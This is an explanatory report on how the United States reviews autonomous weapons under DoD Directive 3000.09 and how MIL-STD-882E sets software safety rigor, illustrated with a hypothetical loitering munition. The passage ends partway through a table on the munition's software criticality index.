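# Pentagon Senior Review of Autonomous Weapons and Software Safety Rigor: DoD Directive 3000.09 and MIL-STD-882E

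## What are the two ways the United States checks autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon can pick out a target and attack it without further human action once someone has switched it on. The United States checks such weapons mainly through two documents from its Department of Defense. DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is a policy that requires senior Pentagon officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. MIL-STD-882E, "System Safety", is an engineering standard for defense systems of every kind. It sets out how engineers look for the ways a system could cause an accident, and how thoroughly they must analyse and test its software.

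The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says that neither document bans autonomous weapons, although some news reports have suggested otherwise. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any lethal autonomous weapons. Since September 2025, the Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War under an executive order, but both documents carry the older name.

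### Selecting and engaging a target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published text of the directive, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group for attack, and engaging it means using force against it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The attack itself may run automatically in both cases. For example, a missile that steers itself onto a ship is semi-autonomous if the crew that fired it chose the ship.

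A hypothetical loitering munition illustrates the line. It is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area and dives on a target. It has a camera and a recogniser, which is software trained to find armoured vehicles in images. Its crew limits it to a 5 km by 5 km square and 30 minutes of flight. In mode A, the recogniser marks possible armoured vehicles on an operator's screen, the operator picks one, and the munition dives on it. In mode B, the recogniser identifies something as an armoured vehicle, and the munition attacks it without an operator picking the target.

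Mode A is semi-autonomous and mode B is autonomous, although both use the same airframe, warhead and recogniser. The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and home in on the target, provided the operator decides what to engage. Mode B would still be autonomous if it had an abort button. If an operator can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, the weapon is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, a type of autonomous weapon system.

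In mode B, the operator's choice of any armoured vehicle inside that square during that half hour does not count as selecting a specific target group under the directive's glossary. A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) treats the breadth of the term as unsettled and suggests only that "any armored vehicle" could be too broad, but the glossary is clearer than that.

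The definition doesn't settle the article's harder case, though. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, they could still be attacking the group the commander selected, or they could be selecting new targets. A munition that can fly for half an hour could easily raise the same question.

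Autonomy in this sense depends on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Some much newer weapons operate under closer human control than they technically need. The company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to fly a whole mission with an operator only supervising, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call once the drone has identified a potential target. The directive's wording leaves some room for such cases because it defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what their users intend.

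The recogniser in the example is a machine-learning function, which means its behaviour comes from data and not from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers typically build one by running many labelled images through a program that adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs match the labels. What the recogniser treats as an armoured vehicle depends on those numbers, so there is no line of code describing an armoured vehicle that an inspector could check. Autonomous weapons do not have to use machine learning. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, quoted an official who expected some future autonomous weapons to work without AI, but also expected AI to play "an increasing role" across a range of systems.

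### The purpose of the directive

One of the directive's two aims is to make unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The Department of Defense counts coding errors, malfunctions, human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the failures that can lead to one. If an enemy's decoy leads the example munition to dive on the wrong object, that is a failure even if every component worked as designed. In the directive, to "minimize" failures means to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. The department expressly rules out minimizing failures by never engaging anything.

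The other aim is to preserve human judgment. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains this as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which does not require manual control. It cites a 2018 US government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, with no single level of judgment suited to every context. In mode B, people must therefore exercise judgment before the attack, when they decide to launch and when they choose a square and a half-hour period in which armoured vehicles are likely to be the enemy's. The directive also requires weapons to be designed to break off an engagement or get further input from the operator if they cannot complete it within the time, area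 and other limits that the commander and operator intended.

There is still disagreement about how much human judgment is enough. Just Security traces much of the confusion about autonomous weapons to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has no formal or agreed definition. The vagueness is deliberate. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates.

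### The purpose of MIL-STD-882E

System safety is the engineering practice of finding hazards in a system, reducing them, and recording who accepts the risk that is left. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original text of MIL-STD-882E, gives its purpose as eliminating hazards where possible and minimising the risk from those that remain. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. In the example munition, a battery that can overheat in its crate is a hazard, and a resulting fire that burns a loader is a mishap. Risk combines how bad a mishap would be with how probable it is.

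MIL-STD-882E divides safety work into eight steps. The program's manager and contractor document their approach, identify hazards, assess the risk of each, and list possible remedies. They then apply the remedies, verify that they work, obtain acceptance of the remaining risk from the proper authority, and keep managing risk for the rest of the system's life. In order of preference, the remedies are a design without the hazard, a design that reduces it, protective features, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For hazards that could kill or seriously injure, engineers should avoid relying on that last group alone.

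As in the directive, the goal of MIL-STD-882E is acceptable risk within the limits of military effectiveness, time and cost. A contractor must follow the standard when the contract requires it. If the contract requires it but lists none of its specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory.

MIL-STD-882E covers software, and the amount of analysis it requires depends on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. The Department of Defense defines software as computer instructions together with "computer data" that enable a computer to perform its functions. On a plain reading, that includes the learned numbers in a recogniser, so the standard covers machine-learning functions without a special clause. That does not mean the standard's methods suit those functions. On its system safety page, the department's engineering office calls further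 development of the discipline "imperative" given the coming influx of autonomous systems and AI features.

MIL-STD-882E covers attacks on the wrong target as well as fires and premature explosions, so its scope overlaps with the directive's. Suppose that in mode B the recogniser classifies a bus as an armoured vehicle and the munition kills the passengers. Nobody intended those deaths, so the event fits both the standard's definition of a mishap and the directive's definition of an unintended engagement. Change 1, a September 2023 amendment to the standard, added a definition of civilian harm, put the reduction of that harm into the statement of purpose, and listed it among the examples of requirements that a program should identify. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traced the amendment to a Pentagon plan for reducing civilian harm,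 which called for safety reviews to consider features such as a planned way to abort a weapon after launch.

### From design to fielding

A weapon program usually begins with a phase where engineers mature the technology and reduce technical risk. The preliminary design review comes near the end of that phase, and there they show that the basic design is sound enough to work out in detail. Most programs start formal development after this review. The largest ones start it at Milestone B, the decision point at which the department commits to developing the weapon. Developmental testing then checks the weapon against its specifications, and operational testing checks whether it works for military users in realistic conditions.

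Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use. Under the directive, a prototype that a unit takes into operations counts as fielded regardless of its route through the acquisition system, but one used only in tests, exercises or experiments does not. Senior review takes place before formal development and again before fielding. System safety work continues from the first designs until disposal.

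### How the directive relies on the standard

Policy officials are responsible for the directive and safety engineers for the standard, but the directive requires weapons to meet the standard. Paragraph 1.2.a(2)(a) requires hardware and software to have appropriate system safety, protection against tampering, and cybersecurity, in accordance with MIL-STD-882E and an instruction on cybersecurity. Paragraph 2.9.a(2) makes the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for software system safety in accordance with the same standard. Both paragraphs also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. If the example munition had only mode A, it would need no senior approval, but its designers would still have to meet MIL-STD-882E.

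Paragraph 1.2.c adds that the senior approvals are "supplementary to the requirements in other applicable policies and issuances". A program subject to senior review must therefore both obtain the approvals and complete its safety work.

The connection is looser in the directive's list of what the senior officials must verify. System safety is on the list at both reviews, but the documents cited beside it concern cybersecurity, technology protection and military requirements, and MIL-STD-882E is not among them. The officials can ask for the results of the safety analysis, but the criteria do not require any particular result under the standard for approval.

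### Timeline

- **11 May 2012:** The Department of Defense issues MIL-STD-882E, which replaces a version from 2000.
- **21 November 2012:** The department issues the first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted it, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank.
- **8 May 2017:** The department amends the directive.
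- **25 January 2023:** Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approves the present version. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* gives changes in the department and the world as reasons, along with a routine requirement to reissue directives within set periods.
- **27 September 2023:** The department issues Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E.
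- **June 2026:** President Donald Trump, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), orders an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

No successor to the 2023 directive was public by early December 2026. The safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, may also change. DeLuca (2024) reported that a technical working group had found 62 gaps in it, and that the Air Force would prepare a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, if the department's standardization council approved one.

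## Which weapons need senior Pentagon approval, and what is checked?

Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon needs senior approval unless it fits one of a few defensive or non-lethal exemptions, or an earlier approval covers it. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

### Systems outside the directive

The directive does not apply to seven kinds of system: cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, mines, unexploded ordnance, and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Laser-guided munitions count as manually guided. An unarmed surveillance drone is excluded even if it flies entirely by itself.

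The directive has excluded cyber capabilities since 2012. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office when the 2023 version came out, told DefenseScoop (2023) that several other policies already governed cyber systems.

Software that suggests targets to human planners probably falls outside the directive too, since it is not itself a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said this would be a "big change".

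The directive applies to non-lethal weapons, although some are exempt from senior review. Exempt weapons must still allow appropriate human judgment and go through realistic testing. The directive sets no requirements for excluded systems.

### The flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. The chart applies when a weapon is proposed for formal development and again when it is proposed for fielding. If the answer to any of the chart's four exemption questions is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process. If all four answers are no, it goes to the senior officials for review.

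A weapon may be exempt from senior review if it is only for semi-autonomous use, or is close enough to a weapon that the officials have already approved. Aegis, the combat system on US Navy warships, and Patriot, the Army's air and missile defense system, both have several modes with different amounts of autonomy. The 2023 wording makes clear that having an autonomous mode brings a weapon into the review process, even if its other modes are semi-autonomous, as Scharre (2023) pointed out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Defensive systems like these may still qualify for another exemption.

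The chart also exempts some weapons that defend people against time-critical attacks, which leave very little time to react, or saturation attacks, which involve too many incoming threats for the defenders to handle one by one. The weapon must defend an installation, vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it. An operator must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it, and its targets must be materiel, the military's word for equipment. Scharre counts aircraft and vehicles, which can have people inside, among the permitted targets, so the exemption seems to allow attacks on a crewed aircraft but not on soldiers on foot.

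A similar exemption applies to operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. Scharre noticed that it is broader in one respect, because the attack does not have to be time-critical or a saturation attack. This is odd, since the usual reason for letting a defensive weapon choose its own targets is that lives depend on reacting faster than a human can, and an uncrewed vehicle has nobody aboard.

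The last exemption is for weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. The 2012 text gives "some forms of electronic attack" as an example, and a drone that jams enemy radars would probably qualify. These weapons do not need an operator to supervise them.

A program that claims an exemption must document it before formal development and again before fielding. Before 2023 the acquisition process had no such step, so a program could complete it without anyone asking whether it needed a senior review. Scharre compares the new requirement to a box that programs have to check. But the directive does not require the senior officials or their staff to look at the documentation.

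Exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, so the same hardware can be exempt in one role and not in another. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a field such as special operations, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon beyond its exemption without specific approval. Using a ship's automatic missile defenses against vehicles ashore, for example, could well exceed the exemption.

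### The example munition in the flow chart

If the example munition has only mode A, in which the operator picks each target, it counts as a semi-autonomous weapon and leaves the chart immediately. If it has both modes, it continues through the chart, even if its crews expect to use mode A almost every time.

Mode B, in which the munition attacks whatever it recognises as an armoured vehicle, qualifies for no exemption and so needs both senior approvals. It has no earlier approval, and its explosive warhead makes it lethal. It searches 25 square kilometres for vehicles to destroy, so it is not defending an installation or a platform against an attack. Adding an abort button would not change this, because supervision helps a lethal weapon qualify for an exemption only if the weapon is used for that kind of defence.

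But suppose the Army used the same munition, with an abort button, to protect a convoy of uncrewed supply trucks. It would circle above the trucks and attack any armoured vehicle it found nearby. This use could plausibly be exempt, since the munition would be operator-supervised, its targets would be materiel, and it would defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. The directive does not limit how far from the trucks the munition could strike, or require it to wait until an armoured vehicle attacks. The recogniser could mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle just as easily in this role as in the one that needs approval.

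A later change to the munition could require a new review if it is substantial enough to take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. The directive lists changes to the system's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets, and expected enemy countermeasures. If the officials approved mode B against armoured vehicles in a desert, a version that also attacked supply trucks would very likely need a new review, and a version for use in forests might need one too.

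It is unclear whether retraining the recogniser on more pictures of the same vehicles in the same desert requires a new review. Retraining changes the algorithm, but the directive does not specify how much change is "substantial". A program could update its recogniser many times without a new review if someone judged each update to be minor. The rule also applies only to modified versions of a weapon. If the enemy starts to use better decoys and nobody alters the munition, the directive does not clearly require a new review, although it does require monitoring for such changes after fielding.

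### The approvers

Both reviews include the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the US military. The third approver before formal development is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees new technology. Before fielding, it is the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees buying and maintaining equipment.

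The military service or agency that wants the weapon sends its request to the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, in the office of the under secretary for policy. All three officials must approve. If any of them does not, the flow chart ends with an instruction not to develop or field the system. The directive sets no deadline for their decision and no procedure for settling disagreements among them.

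### The criteria

The officials must verify seven things at each review. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design has the capabilities that commanders and operators need to exercise appropriate judgment | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its interfaces, doctrine and training allow appropriate judgment and lawful, careful use |
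| Limits on an engagement | The design keeps engagements within the intended time, area and other limits, or else stops them or asks the operator | No separate criterion |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned use account for it | No separate criterion |
| Safety and security | The design addresses and minimizes failures | Safety and security features are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
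| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability, effectiveness and suitability under realistic conditions | Tests assess performance under realistic conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| Training | No separate criterion | Training and doctrine are adequate, and operators and commanders use them to understand the system's limits |
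| Operator's interface | No separate criterion | Trained operators can readily understand it, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off |
| AI | Plans exist to ensure consistency with the Pentagon's AI principles and strategy | Use of the AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

Before formal development, the officials mostly review documents. Four of the criteria concern the design, two concern plans, and the last requires a completed preliminary legal review. Some of this is unavoidable because the weapon does not yet exist in its final form. For mode B, the officials might see a description of how the recogniser would choose targets and a plan for testing it against decoys, but they would not need to see proof that it could distinguish a bus from an armoured vehicle.

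The review before fielding requires more than plans, but only two of the criteria use the word "demonstrated". One is about human judgment, and the other is about reprogramming the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The main testing criterion requires tests to "assess" the system's reliability and effectiveness, but does not specify what result they must produce. The officials would presumably reject a weapon that performed badly, but the criterion does not require them to.

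As the table shows, the officials have to check the 2023 criterion on risk to non-targets only before formal development, when they have a design and an intended use to go on. Scharre welcomed this criterion because much of the worry about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. By the time of fielding, there should be test results showing how often mode B attacks buses, but no criterion specifically requires the officials to verify that the number is low. The officials likewise have to check the limits on time and area only before formal development, although the directive's general policy requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that weapons will stay within them.

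### No numerical pass mark

Neither list of criteria contains a number. If tests showed mode B attacking a civilian vehicle once in every 200 flights, the officials would have no figure in the directive to compare that rate with. They would have to decide whether the risk was "acceptable" given the mission.

The directive ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A munition that could destroy a bus should have to meet a stricter standard than a jammer that could interrupt a radio. This is a reasonable argument for setting several numerical thresholds instead of one, but it doesn't justify having none.

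Paragraph 2.3.b requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapon systems, which would be numbers or something close to them. Scharre expected this to help answer how safe an autonomous weapon needs to be before the officials can approve it. However, the paragraph sets no deadline and treats the thresholds as part of setting research priorities. Neither list of criteria mentions them. The under secretary responsible for the thresholds is also not one of the approvers before fielding, when most of the test results would be available.

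### The working group

The 2023 directive created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support the approvers. Its members represent the General Counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the director of operational testing, several parts of the Joint Staff, and the under secretaries for policy, acquisition and research. Contractors cannot be members. The Army, Navy and Air Force have no seats, but they can ask the group whether a weapon needs a review and what problems the review might raise.

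Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the working group's job was "to essentially put the paper package together" for the senior officials, who make the decision. Under the 2012 directive, it was not clear where a program should go to start a review or ask whether it needed one. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the working group and the flow chart had turned a vague process into one that people could follow. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association read the changes as a "green light" for commanders and project managers, who could now proceed with more certainty, so a clearer review may speed up autonomous weapons programs as well as restrain them.

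### The waiver

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any of the four officials who approve weapons at either stage can request a waiver. The directive does not define urgent military need or limit how long a waiver can last. Scharre calls the clause an escape from the approval process, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping it.

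A waiver covers only the senior approvals and their criteria. The services must still test the weapon, follow MIL-STD-882E and conduct a legal review, because other sections of the directive require these steps. However, senior officials no longer have to verify that the services have completed them.

Section 1061 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 now requires the department to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days after issuing a waiver. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, the notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. It must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long the department expects it to last. The waiver does not need the committees' approval.

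### Changes since 2012

The Department of Defense made only administrative changes to the 2012 text before replacing it in 2023. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers | At both stages: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The Vice Chairman replaces the Chairman; the research and acquisition under secretaries each take one stage |
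| Supervised defense of people | Exempt for installations and for onboard defense of crewed platforms | Also exempt if the weapon is elsewhere on a network |
| Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles | No exemption | Exempt |
| People as targets | The exemption for supervised defense does not extend to "selecting humans as targets" | The exemptions for supervised defense cover "materiel targets" only |
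| Number of criteria | Five before formal development, six before fielding | Seven at each stage |
| AI | No specific provisions | Requirements on AI principles, testing and robustness |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No rule on when they need a new review | New review if the differences are substantial |
| System safety | Requires "safeties" without citing MIL-STD-882E | Cites MIL-STD-882E |
| Waiver | The approvers request it together, and it cannot cover the legal review | Any one of four officials can request it, with no stated exception for the legal review |

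MIL-STD-882E had been in force for six months when the first version of the directive came out. The department could have cited it then, but the two documents were not directly connected until 2023.

The approvers changed mostly because the Pentagon was reorganised. In 2018 the department split the office for acquisition, technology and logistics into the two offices that now share its role in the reviews. The military's part in the decision also moved down one level, from the Chairman to the Vice Chairman.

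Neither version of the directive bans autonomous weapons that target people, but both exclude them from the exemption for supervised defense. A weapon that selected soldiers on foot and used lethal force against them would therefore need senior approval. Scharre concluded that the new wording on materiel targets did not change the substance.

The exemptions became wider. To be exempt under the 2012 directive, a supervised weapon had to be in the same place as the people it defended, who could therefore shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The current directive drops that requirement. Scharre gives the example of a system like Aegis on an uncrewed ship, which would have needed senior approval before but can now be exempt.

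The 2023 text also dropped a 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to start choosing their own targets if they lose contact with their operators. The requirement may be unnecessary, because a weapon designed to switch to choosing its own targets would have an autonomous mode, and would therefore need a senior review unless an exemption applied. If a weapon switched by accident, that would be a failure, and the general requirements on testing and safety would apply.

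The 2023 text is stricter elsewhere. The old version required a weapon to complete its engagements within the time the commander intended, and the new one adds limits on area. Scharre took this to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". But testing now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, where it previously had to "ensure" it. Scharre called this a softer requirement, though it is also more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in every battle.

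The 2023 version kept the directive's basic structure but changed whether some weapons need a review. A supervised weapon on an uncrewed ship may no longer need one, while an approved weapon now does if its target set changes substantially. Most commentators saw the new version as a clarification. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) found that it added clarity without making substantial changes, and the Pentagon's own announcement, by Garamone, described the core as unchanged. Human Rights Watch agreed that the basic structure was the same but considered this a missed opportunity, partly because key terms were still ambiguous.

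### The 2026 order to revise the directive

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026, so the 90-day deadline was 3 September. The order is addressed to the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, and appears in section 3(a) of the memorandum that the White House published as NSPM-11. The yearly reviews are meant to account for "the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems".

The memorandum does not mention the senior review or specify which parts of the directive should change. The new text must respect the chain of command and be consistent with the memorandum's general policy on AI. Under that policy, agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase that an official who wanted fewer senior reviews could cite. But agencies must also ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability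 as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Read strictly, this requirement could make it harder to approve a version of mode B that flew out of radio contact after launch.

The policy also aims to prevent any company from disabling or restricting an AI system that the military depends on. Earlier in 2026, the AI company Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying the models were not reliable enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier AI models (the most advanced general-purpose models) in such weapons.

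Some Democrats in Congress feared that the revision would weaken safety rules. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, one was how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking US troops by mistake. Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 update, was less worried about a revision. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Horowitz argued that the military would put reliability first, but also saw an opportunity for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

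The directive sets out how to get approval for weapons that choose their own targets. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, but that is misleading if it means that a person approves each target.

By early December 2026, the department had published neither a revision nor an explanation of the delay. If it has finished a revision without publishing it, Congress should know, because the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. Basumallik and colleagues note that the briefing must describe the change and give the reasons for it.

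On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plan to discuss its powers with Congress, including those over acquisition. If the command can buy its own weapons, the directive will probably need an amendment, because the 2023 text makes the military departments, the defense agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for submitting weapons for senior review, but no other combatant command.

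## How does MIL-STD-882E decide how much rigor software needs?

MIL-STD-882E bases the amount of safety work on how severe an accident the software could contribute to and how much control it has over dangerous hardware. Together, these two factors determine the software criticality index, which runs from 1 to 5. Each index has a level of rigor, a minimum set of analyses and tests, and index 1 is the most demanding. Exempting a weapon from senior review does not change its software's index.

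### Finding the hazards

Engineers first list everything the system does and work out how each function could go wrong. Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide for weapon programs, gives four cases: the function may fail to happen when it should, malfunction, happen out of sequence, or happen at the wrong time. Engineers also look for functions that nobody meant to include, which are a particular problem with off-the-shelf components.

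One function of the example munition is to recognise armoured vehicles. If it misses a tank, the munition may circle for half an hour and achieve nothing, but if it mistakes a bus for a tank, the passengers may die. Under the guide, a function takes the severity of its worst consequence, so this function is rated on the possible deaths of the passengers.

### Severity and probability

The Department of Defense sorts accidents into four severity categories. An accident falls into a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria.

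| Severity category | Injury or illness | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | At least one lost work day | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | No lost work day | Less than $100,000 |

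An accident that kills one person is catastrophic, the highest severity category, and so is an accident that kills 40. Environmental damage also counts, and it is catastrophic if it is irreversible and significant and negligible if it is minimal.

Engineers then estimate how likely the accident is and read the risk level from a matrix. The probabilities below are examples from an appendix to the standard. A program may define its own figures if it documents them. A program without data relies on verbal descriptions, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item".

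| Probability level | Example figure | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B. Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C. Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D. Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
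| E. Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F. Eliminated | Cannot happen | None | None | None | None |

The risk level can depend on whether accidents are counted per flight or per flight hour, and the standard allows either. Suppose the munition's engine cuts out and it falls and kills someone once in every 1,500 flights. Counted per flight, the accident is remote and the risk is serious. But if each flight lasts 30 minutes, the same rate is one death every 750 flight hours, which makes the accident occasional and the risk high.

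### Why software gets no failure probability

Batteries of the same design vary and age, so engineers can estimate how often one will overheat by testing many of them or looking up how similar ones have performed. Software fails differently because copies of a program are identical and do not wear out. A coding error gives the same wrong result in every copy whenever the conditions that trigger it arise, and nobody has records from which to estimate how often those conditions will arise for a new weapon in a new war.

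The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. Software is generally written for one application, so there is no historical data, and the methods for estimating hardware reliability do not apply to it. MIL-STD-882E therefore replaces probability with how much control the software has.

The accident as a whole still gets a probability level, and engineers have to consider how software affects it. They can do this with a fault tree, a diagram that traces how separate failures combine to cause an accident. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities recommend setting the probability of software failure to 1 in these diagrams. Suppose that in mode A, where the operator picks each target, operators fail to notice 1 in 50 of the recogniser's mistakes. The diagram would then give a probability of 1 in 50 for an attack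 on a bus. In mode B, where the munition attacks whatever it recognises as an armoured vehicle, the probability would be 1. These numbers show how much the design depends on the software being right, and are not forecasts.

### The five control categories

The software control category describes what a function can do and what could stop it from causing an accident.

| Control category | Role of the software |
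|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | It controls potentially hazardous hardware, and there is no planned, safe way to detect a problem and intervene before an accident |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | It controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. Or it displays information that requires the operator to take a predetermined action immediately to prevent or limit an accident |
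| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | It issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition. Or it produces safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several such protections |
| 4. Influential | It produces safety-related information that the operator uses to make decisions, but avoiding an accident does not require the operator to act |
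| 5. No safety impact | It does not control hazardous hardware or provide information that matters for safety |

Here, unlike in the directive, "autonomous" describes a software function that nothing can safely interrupt, whether or not it is involved in choosing targets. Category 1 also covers complex functions with many interfaces, parallel processors and time-critical safety tasks.

Software can intervene as well as a person, because the standard uses the term "control entity", which the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities define to include software. A separate program that checked the recogniser's targets and could call off the attack might therefore move mode B from category 1 to category 2 without any human involvement, provided the check was independent and left enough time to intervene.

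### From the matrix to the tasks

The severity category and the control category together give the software criticality index.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

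The next table gives the tasks for each index. Requirements are what the software must do, the architecture is its main parts and how they connect, and the design is how each part works in detail. The last column gives the risk level that a program must record if it leaves the tasks unspecified or incomplete.

| Index | What the program must analyse | Testing | Default risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety testing | High |
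| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Nothing | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | Nothing | None | Not a safety matter |

The index does not measure risk, although its matrix looks much like the risk matrix. Index 1 means that a design needs more analysis and testing, not that it is unacceptable. The index also does not depend on how well the software works. A recogniser that is right 99.9% of the time gets the same index as one that is right 60% of the time, if both have the same role.

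A program can use a different matrix if its military department or agency formally approves it. The standard's guidance on software recommends that any substitute require at least as much work as the original.

### The index of the example munition

In mode B, a mistake by the recogniser could kill the passengers of a bus, so the severity is catastrophic. Nobody can call off the attack, so the recogniser is in control category 1. Together, the severity and category give it index 1, which means the program must analyse the recogniser's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. Adding an abort button could move the recogniser to category 2 if the operator had enough time and information to use it, but the index would still be 1 because catastrophic hazards get index 1 in both categories.

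The severity is the same in mode A, since an operator who trusts a wrong label could also attack the bus. The control category changes, and the program has some choice about that.

| Role of the recogniser | Control category | Index | Code analysis | Default risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode B, no way to intervene | 1 | 1 | Required | High |
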